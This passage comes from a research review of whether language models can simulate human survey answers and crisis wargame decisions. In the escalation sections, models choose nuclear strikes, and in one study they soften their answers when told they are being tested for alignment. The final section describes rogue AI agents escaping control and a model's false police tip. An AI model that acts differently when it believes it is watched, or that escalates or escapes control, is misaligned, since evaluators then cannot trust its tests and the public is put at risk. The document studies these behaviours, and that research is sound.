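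Simulated members also rarely changed their minds. Discussion had not significantly weakened the biases among people either, so a simulation could get a group's result right without reproducing how its members influence one another. Simulated members disagreed more than people did on the epidemic problem and less on the other two. For the trade proposal, the variance of final answers within groups with leaders was 0.012 in the simulation and 0.042 among people, on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons cover only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of groups, because in the others at least one simulated member gave no usable answer.

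### Who responds most?

A government may also want to know whose minds a message will change. Zhu and colleagues checked whether each treatment had a stronger or weaker effect on people with particular traits, such as conservatives or people comfortable with risk, in both the human and simulated data. The human and simulated classifications matched in 91 of 108 comparisons (84.3 percent).

In every one of those matches, neither people nor the model showed a significant difference. The model reproduced none of the six significant differences in the human data, and it produced eleven that people did not show. A program that always answered "no difference" would have matched the human result in 102 of the 108 comparisons, or 94.4 percent.

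But this doesn't prove that the model can't identify who responds most, because the six human differences may be mostly noise. With 108 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, we would expect about five significant results by chance even if no trait mattered. A proper test of the model would need treatments known to affect some groups much more than others.

### Correcting a simulation with human answers

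Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. The analyst simulates everyone, surveys a random subset of real people, and uses the subset to estimate the simulation's error:

θ(corrected) = θ(simulated, all) + [θ(human, subset) − θ(simulated, subset)]

Here θ is the treatment effect. Suppose the simulated effect averages 0.30 across everyone. In the subset, the effect is 0.12 among people and 0.28 in the simulation. The simulation is 0.16 too high there, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.28, or 0.14.

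The same sum can be written as 0.12 + (0.30 − 0.28). It starts with the human effect in the subset, which the simulation then adjusts for how the subset happens to differ from everyone else. If every simulated effect were 0.50 higher, the corrected estimate would still be 0.14. The method can therefore remove a large bias, but only because the model's estimate of the average effect cancels out. To improve on the human estimate, the model must predict how individuals differ.

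This limits how much human data a simulation can replace. Even if an analyst weights the adjustment optimally and has unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls only by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers within each condition. With a correlation of about 0.2, as Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the variance falls by 4 percent, about the same as adding four people for every hundred surveyed.

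Zhu and colleagues' results fit this calculation. Correcting the simulation with a quarter of the human results from the individual experiments reduced its typical error from 0.224 to 0.112, but almost all of the improvement came from the human answers. The average error was 0.086 with human answers alone, 0.100 with the full correction, and 0.085 when the simulated adjustment was given a weight of about 0.12.

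The simulation did not reliably correct skewed human samples, such as those with too many conservatives. Zhu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of skew in 120,000 random draws. The simulated adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction in 53.9 percent of them, little better than chance, and made it more accurate in only 40.7 percent. With a quarter of the human results, the correction raised the typical error from 0.075 to 0.091. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have affected different groups similarly, which would leave little for the simulation to correct. They still conclude that simulated answers can be informative in the way a biased human sample is, but these results give that comparison little support.

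Better predictions of individuals would make the method more valuable. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when this and related methods improve precision. They also provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and simulated answers.

### Choosing experiments and testing questions

Simulations are more useful for deciding which experiments to run on people. Based on pilot runs, Zhu and colleagues estimate that simulating all 771 groups in all three experiments would cost about $980. If a ministry had 20 possible messages about rationing but could afford to test only five on people, it could simulate all 20 and then run a human trial of the five most promising to measure the size of their effects.

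The 0.81 correlation probably overstates how well this would work, because it compares effects from many different experiments, whereas the ministry has to rank similar messages about one subject. The second archive in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* is a better guide. It covers 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. The correlations there were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so a ministry that would otherwise ask a panel of experts may lose little accuracy by using a model.

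Screening can still reject a good treatment, and the ministry won't find out if it tests only the messages the model ranked highest. It should also include one or two that the model ranked low. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) gives a small example of a simulation suggesting a different conclusion from a human trial. The study tested two ways for software to learn an editor's preferences. In the simulation, both methods beat a version that learned nothing, after a single round. With 30 human editors, only one method produced a significant improvement over time, and fatigue may explain some of that, since the participants using it mostly deleted sentences.

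Simulated pilot studies can also reveal badly worded questions, even when the simulated answers are unlike people's. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that gives a draft survey to 50 personas and examines the reasoning the model writes before each answer. In one example, a question asked how often people had come across online content made with AI. Some personas answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, while others answered "often" because they thought they would. The question therefore measured confidence in spotting AI content as well as exposure to it. The tool suggested asking instead how often people had seen content they believed was made with AI.

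The simulations produced more new criticisms than human pilots did, and better ones, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve experienced researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems they had found separately through human pilots or interviews. The model's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, but that matters less here because a researcher can reread the question and judge whether it is ambiguous. For example, a survey about the blockade might ask whether the government should respond "firmly". If some personas take that to mean sending warships and others a formal protest, the researcher can fix the wording without knowing how many real people would read it each way.

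## Do simulated players decide as people do in crisis games?

Crisis games are harder to simulate than surveys, because players decide more than once, argue with teammates and respond to an opponent. In the two most complete comparisons with human players, language models often made the same choices as people in the opening move. But they imitated team discussions badly, and in one of the studies their later choices matched people's about as often as random guesses would. Most other research on models in crises has no human players, so its alarming results about nuclear escalation are evidence about the models rather than about leaders.

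### Experts in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the larger comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia, and sorted them into 48 teams. Their version published in October 2024 covers 107 experts. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, and so are the figures. It is still worth checking whether newer models fail in the same ways.

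Each team played officials advising the US president. In the scenario, a US carrier group had met many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the president wanted to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan for a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

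To simulate a team, a single model wrote a discussion among six players, whose backgrounds were drawn from those of real participants, and then chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by people (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94% | 65% |
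| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The matches in the first column are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. An action counts as a match if the difference between human and simulated frequencies is not statistically significant. This standard is lenient because, with so few games, even sizable differences may not be significant. If half of the human teams and 65 percent of the simulated ones chose an action, it would probably still count as a match.

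Counting matches also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. Someone studying the risk of war would care far more about those choices than about whether a team increased defence production, which all three models favoured more than people did.

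The models' aggression, measured as each team's aggressive actions minus its de-escalatory ones, depended partly on how the researchers ran the simulation. Models that first wrote out a discussion were more aggressive than models that named the team's actions straight away. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to push GPT-4o past them. Writing a discussion also made all three models choose more actions in total, which took them further from people. Adjusting the discussion to match human aggression would therefore have made the number of actions less realistic.

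Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the first priority on the list, protecting American lives, influenced its choices more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose the rule of holding fire unless fired upon.

The simulated team discussions were unrealistic. Players made short statements, rarely disagreed, and seldom responded to what a teammate had just said except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

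Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, then every member as an aggressive sociopath, and neither description significantly changed any model's actions in either move. Changing the mix of ages, genders and professional backgrounds had no significant effect either. Surveys usually have the opposite problem, with personas influencing the answers too much. The long briefing may have outweighed the few words about each player, or a model that speaks for the whole team may not keep its members distinct. The researchers say it is unclear whether having a model play each person individually would work better.

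The table's last two columns show another difference between people and models, in how closely a team's second move followed its first. Human teams that began by de-escalating were 29 points less likely to be aggressive in the second move than those that began aggressively. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, but only about half the human gap for the other two models. GPT-4o's teams were nearly always aggressive in the second move, however they started.

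The models did best at reproducing which changes to the scenario affected human teams' choices. China's posture had a significant effect, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 differed only in that the crew's training also affected its choices. But two of the three changes had no significant effect on the human teams, and a simulation can match that result if its choices change little whatever the scenario.

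### Newer models and student teams

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students in four teaching simulations. The simulations covered the Middle East, tension between the United States and China over Taiwan, the dispute over Greenland and the wider Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action. In every simulation except the wildfire, the groups then heard and discussed the results and chose again.

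| Model | Same choice as students, round one | Same choice as students, round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. Four models did better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

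Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex, but a simpler explanation for at least some of it is probably missing information. The prompt printed with the study requires both rounds in a single answer, so the models had to choose their second-round actions without learning what the other teams had done in the first, which the students knew. It also has one model decide for every country in the simulation, whereas separate groups of students played the rival governments. A fairer test would give each country its own copy of the model and tell each copy the results between rounds.

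The sample is also small. With 63 decisions in the first round, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the top four models are effectively tied. The second round had only 45 decisions. Because each decision came from a single group of students, the study can't show how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only 55 percent of the time, Gemini's 54 percent is about as good as a simulation could get. The students were also not experts, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the models choose as experienced officials do.

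The models agreed with each other slightly more than they agreed with people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the six models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students included, a gap too small to support a strong conclusion. The differences between simulations are more suggestive. Models matched students best in the wildfire simulation, where the organisations mostly have to cooperate, and worst in the Arctic simulation, where governments compete over territory.

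The models also tended to explain their choices in cooperative terms. About a third of each model's explanations focused mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few justified an action as a way to weaken a rival. Yet all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A modeller who reads only the explanations could easily underestimate how harshly a simulated government acts.

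### Escalation games without human players

Headlines about warlike AI mostly come from games in which models play every side. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of the game, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model without preference tuning, escalated most. Without human players in the same game, we can't tell whether its aggression was a defect or was closer to how people would have played. The second is possible because untuned models often imitate survey respondents better than tuned ones do.

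The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025) used 400 separate scenarios instead of a running game. Its seven models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to advise real nuclear-armed states. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often for the United States (10 percent of answers) and most often for North Korea (31 percent). The findings on the United States differ, but both could be right, since the earlier benchmark covered force in general and the later one covered nuclear options.

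The gap between North Korea and the United States might reflect a stereotype, or it might reflect real differences in doctrine, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their design whether such differences are appropriate. They have no human answers for comparison, and they call for experts to respond to the same scenarios.

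The models' answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the models chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The benchmark does not show that this variation matches how divided real leaders might be in such cases.

Wording and settings also affect how aggressive a model is. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised a model's rate of nuclear options by at most 8 points, less than the choice of country did. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* replayed Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from the company Mistral. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and lowering the temperature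 from 1 to 0.01 cut it by 48 percent. The paper argues that calls to restrict such models are therefore premature. These reductions may reassure officials who want cautious advice, although they come from one model and ten runs of each version. They are a problem for forecasting, because if a setting unrelated to the simulated governments can halve their aggression, the original level was not a measurement of those governments.

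Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested an even smaller change, adding one sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Twenty models played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of low or high chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model.

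The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Real leaders don't read a sentence about alignment tests, so this shift must be specific to the models. An analyst should be wary of mentioning tests or evaluations in a simulation prompt.

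Some changes of wording, however, describe a different crisis, and a good simulation should respond to them. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play six governments and organisations in the dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. Real governments would probably react in the same directions, but the study doesn't show whether they would react as strongly.

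### Why the models use nuclear weapons in one game and avoid them in another

In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) simulated crises between two fictional superpowers, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. The two studies used models from overlapping families, so how the games were set up probably explains much of the difference.

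The length of Payne's games is one reason so many of them included nuclear use. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, or about 16 each, and both sides made a decision every turn. If each of the roughly 31 decisions in a game independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one strike. A long game can therefore make rare behaviour look common, but a chance that small would not produce the 95 percent rate in Payne's games.

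The game's rules may also have influenced the models' choices. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player who made concessions while the other side escalated would lose ground. These rules make it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The most conciliatory action any model chose was to return to the starting line, in about 7 percent of decisions.

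The game also simulated accidents with nuclear weapons. With a small probability, the software replaced a player's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that player was informed. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour most. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaves under pressure. That matters to a government considering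 a model as an adviser, whether or not the model resembles a human leader.

Payne's games also suggest that a leader's described personality affects what newer models write more than how they play. One of the two leaders was cautious and intellectual, and the other was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini played the second leader, it repeatedly described its reputation for unpredictability as a strategic asset. But each model kept its own distinctive style of play whichever leader it played. The games would therefore have told a researcher more about how Gemini and GPT-5.2 differ than about how the two leaders differ.

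Panda and Reddie suggest why models escalate so readily. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn from the threats but not the doubts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark so rarely chose to use nuclear weapons.

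Earlier computer players had a similar reputation. Lamparth and colleagues, citing a 2021 history of wargaming at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, report that replacing human players with computer models made games more "rational" but also increased nuclear use. The usual explanation is that computers lack moral values and empathy. Those early programs were not trained on the literature on deterrence, so training text can't explain their behavior. Rules that reward escalation could produce the same result in both early programs and language models.

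Payne could separate the models' effect from that of the rules by having people play the same game. If human players also used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the more likely cause. If they rarely did, the models would be poor stand-ins even for players, and worse ones for leaders. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

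### Do expert players predict leaders?

Even a model that matched expert players on every action would help a forecaster only if those players choose what leaders would choose, and there is little evidence that they do. Experience should bring their choices closer to leaders', since a former naval officer knows better than a student which options a fleet can carry out. But neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Solopova and colleagues gave their scenarios to serving ministers, and a fictional crisis has no real decision to compare with. The problem is worse for nuclear war because, as Panda and Reddie point out, there are no nuclear wars between states to observe.

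Players are also in a different position from leaders. In the Taiwan Strait game they only advised the president, and the script then continued regardless of their advice about the weapon, though real leaders overrule their advisers too. Players who order a strike also don't have to live with its consequences. Payne argues that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis, and a game can reproduce only a little of that fear. Panda and Reddie mention that players, like official doctrine, seem to overstate how willing people are to use nuclear weapons, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

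This makes similarity to human players an unreliable measure of progress. Suppose expert players attack a blockading fleet in 20 percent of games because nothing real is at stake, while real cabinets would attack in 5 percent of such crises. A model that attacks in 8 percent of games is 12 percentage points from the players but only 3 from the cabinets, so tuning it to match the players would make its forecasts of real crises worse.

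A match between players and models on a fixed menu also can't show that either would have thought of the offer a real cabinet would make. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. Leaders often make conditional offers too.

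Human wargames are still useful, because many of them are not meant as forecasts. Some train officers. Others explore a new problem, and their designers want to know which intelligence the players ignored, or whether a team restrained its most aggressive member. Players can explain their choices in the discussion after the game. Panda and Reddie's objection to replacing people is strongest for these kinds of games. The simulated teams in the Taiwan Strait game barely argued, so their transcripts could not have shown how a real team settles a disagreement.

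How players' choices change between versions of a game may be a better guide to leaders' behavior than the choices themselves. If experts respond more forcefully to an aggressive China than to a cautious one, leaders may well do so too, even if they would be more restrained in both cases. In Zhu and colleagues' foreign-policy experiments, simulated groups matched human ones on four of six such effects, which gives some support to using models to estimate them.

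### Opponents, facilitators and scenario writers

A language model can be useful in a wargame without predicting what people would decide. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations* describes a prototype in which Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, who work for the German armed forces' planning office, tried language models in several roles. They first built the prototype at a NATO hackathon in Amsterdam in 2024. A human player defends the Baltic states for ten rounds by playing cards that stand for military, cyber or political actions. The attacker also plays cards and tries to capture seven strategic locations. The defender wins by holding at least four of them and keeping morale, communications and resources above set levels. If the defender fails, or if tension rises too far, both sides lose.

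The prototype used a language model, mainly GPT-3.5, as the attacker. The model played simplistically and favoured military action even when the situation or its instructions called for something subtler. Weller and colleagues suspect that the game's design partly caused this, and a current model would probably play better. They had tried GPT-4 but preferred GPT-3.5, in part because it had fewer restrictions on military questions.

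The model did better at smaller jobs. It wrote new cards based on real events, such as the 2015 cyberattack on the German parliament, and the developers checked and adjusted each card before adding it to the game. It answered questions about the rules, which helps players who are embarrassed to ask a human facilitator the same thing twice. It also played a journalist in the conflict zone who reported a power cut without revealing that the attacker had caused it, so the player had to work out what had happened. The main drawback was that waiting for the model's replies slowed down each round. Weller and colleagues rely on their experience of building and checking the game, and did not compare the model with human facilitators in a trial. They conclude that models should take supporting roles and should not handle the parts of the game that determine the outcome.

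Panda and Reddie would also use models to help the people who run the game. A model could look for contradictions in a scenario before anyone plays it, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's stated reason did not fit the decision. A person can check each of these results against the scenario or the notes, but cannot check a prediction of what a foreign cabinet will decide that way.

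Having a model write the scenario is risky because the wording can influence the human players. If its training text favours threats and resolve, the model may describe every crisis as a test of credibility, and the players may respond by escalating. The analyst studying the blockade could have a colleague write a second version of the briefing and check whether teams that read it choose differently.

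Using a model as an opponent is easier to justify when the aim is to widen the players' thinking. Weller and colleagues recall the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can draw up a list of things that would never occur to them. A model playing the blockading navy might inspect ships for contraband, let food through but stop fuel, or offer safe passage to one minister's home port. Even an unlikely move would be worth seeing if the experts playing the cabinet had no plan for it.

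## What follows for forecasting crises that involve AI?

An AI system can cause a crisis by malfunctioning, by escaping its operators' control, or by drawing states into a race to build a more powerful one. Small incidents already happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists two that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Its model Claude gave police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and it submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging incidents may become persistent as autonomous agents spread through the economy.

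Governments have little experience with large crises that involve AI. An analyst who wants to simulate their response therefore has few past decisions to put in the prompt or check the model's answers against.

### What a forecaster would have to predict

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced it to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

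Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed rogue agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

To predict what officials will do, a simulation therefore has to predict whom they will blame. Suppose simulated officials respond to each culprit as real ones would, but blame China in 60 percent of runs when real officials would do so 20 percent of the time. If confrontation follows only when officials blame China, the simulation's estimate of the probability of confrontation will be three times the true value.

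In two of the runs, players also tried to anticipate how the public would react. They worried first about panic, and later about people taking their own measures against the machines. Pollsters have little reason to ask about such an event in advance, so questions about it would resemble the unfamiliar ones on which simulated surveys made their largest errors.

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that the president will order a shutdown, the infected systems might not stop. Players in all four runs wanted to shut these systems down but doubted that the government could, because private companies, some of them possibly foreign, build and run them. The forecaster also has to predict how these companies would respond.

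The players also had to guess what the rogue agents were trying to achieve. Simulating officials doesn't help with that, but running AI models might.

### When the model is the thing to predict

A forecaster who wants to know what an AI agent would do can run the agent itself, so the model no longer has to stand in for a person. If it makes the same choice a hundred times, that is a finding about the agent, though in a simulation of a human cabinet it would probably be an error.

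The finding applies only to the model version she ran, with the tools it had, in the setting she built. Versions can differ greatly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play a game about racing to develop AI. Of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time in the first five rounds, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time.

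Tools matter because without them a model can only describe calling the police. After Claude's false tip, Anthropic said it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. This should prevent similar accidents, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions an escaped agent would operate in.

Changing a simulation's setup can reverse its result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, without the demonstrations. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

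League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, may cause escalation. However, they ran each version only a few times. Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games, but players in those games, unlike in League and Dawson's, were given goals and chose from a menu of options. League and Dawson say they don't know which of these two differences mattered.

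An older experiment suggests that goals matter even when models can propose any action instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, two AI leaders disputed a province. Each leader's persona included an instruction either to avoid war no matter what or to pursue national aims even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games when both leaders had the peaceful instruction, in 4 of 20 when one did, and in 14 of 20 when neither did.

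This makes it hard to use a language model to stand in for a rogue AI agent, because the agent's goal was the main thing the RAND players didn't know. A forecaster who writes a goal into the prompt will mostly learn what follows from her own guess about that goal.

### People and models in the same AI race

Researchers have compared people and models directly in a simplified race between AI developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the human experiment, which paired participants as rivals. In each round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

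A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasted nine. The player who was further ahead at the end won a large prize, but might then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was

q = p(max) × (unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

where p(max) was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, someone who won a nine-round race after six unsafe choices, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

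People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people were more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and whether cautious people played more safely, but they found no clear evidence of either. In unplanned analyses, the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds of a player also choosing it were about 1.8 times as high in their fullest model. People also tended to take more risks when they fell behind. These patterns come from 338 people and need to be replicated, but they suggest that forecasters should pay close attention to what each side has just seen the other do.

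A standard game-theory calculation would have predicted people's choices poorly. At its main settings, it predicted that players would choose unsafe development 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. It matched people's choices better only when the researchers allowed for much more random behaviour.

Pham and colleagues then gave the same game to language models. They also sorted players into four rough types based on patterns in the human data, such as starting cautiously or copying the rival.

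| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Players in the most common type |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 83% |

Most of the models varied much less than people. A second, more detailed analysis found eleven patterns of play. People used all eleven, while the two Claude models used two of them almost exclusively.

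GPT-5.4-nano came closest in the table to people's rate of unsafe development, but it lacked their habit of reacting to the rival. In a statistical model of people's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the combined influence of five factors, whereas no factor strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices. About half of its games also fitted none of the eleven patterns. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mainly to the rival's last move, but it chose unsafe development less than half as often as they did.

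Models may also lose track of the state of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but anyone who simulates a long crisis should still check that the model can report who has done what, because a plausible next move could be based on a mistaken account of the situation.

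The human players were not executives or ministers, and real AI companies have investors, regulators and more than one rival. The experiment therefore shows how models differ from people in a simplified race, but not which group's behaviour, if either, would predict what happens in a real one.

### Crisis exercises with officials

Officials have rehearsed more realistic AI crises since early 2025, but no published study appears to have put a team simulated by language models through the same exercise and compared its choices with the officials'. Lamparth and colleagues came closest. They compared how experts and language models played a Taiwan Strait game in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired, but those models are now old.

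Many people have taken part in AI crisis exercises. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which are also part of RAND's series. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on another scenario, Two Moonshots. In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the think tank ran with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

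Exercises in Europe brought out details that a prompt could easily omit. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were launching cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run.

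The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis at all. They also knew that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting that the government had made a mistake by funding it. A prompt that opens by describing the situation as a national crisis settles the first question before a simulated cabinet can debate it, and leaving out the funding removes one of the cabinet's main reasons to hesitate.

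The published accounts can't be used to score a simulation. Smith and colleagues list the issues players raised and the capabilities and plans they wanted, but not how many players favoured each response. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts, so even a complete record of the players' choices would largely show how analysts act when they play officials.

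*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes a simulation of HAIWIRE, a game that gives players a random AI incident followed by a series of complications. A single AI player stood in for the whole group and finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need twenty minutes or more. Its answer covered technical, human and institutional problems, but the exercise had no human answers to compare it with, so whether people would have answered similarly is unknown.

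Organisers of human exercises could make such a comparison possible with little extra work. They would ask each player to choose a response privately before the discussion and again after it. Researchers would give simulated players the same briefing, using a model and prompt they had fixed beforehand. This would show whether the simulated players' choices match those of the people in the room, but not whether they match those of a real cabinet.

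### Three illustrations of how errors grow

Small errors in a simulation can become large errors in a forecast. The probabilities in these illustrations are assumptions unless they come from a study.

In the first illustration, a simulation nearly loses a rare choice. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance of doing something drastic in any AI crisis, such as cutting the country off from the global internet, but the simulation puts the chance at 0.5 percent. Over 20 independent crises, the true chance of at least one drastic choice is

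1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

The simulation implies a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 10 percent. A planner who relied on it would treat something that will probably happen as a remote possibility. The analyst might not even notice the option, since it has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Simulated answers are often too alike, which can cause this error.

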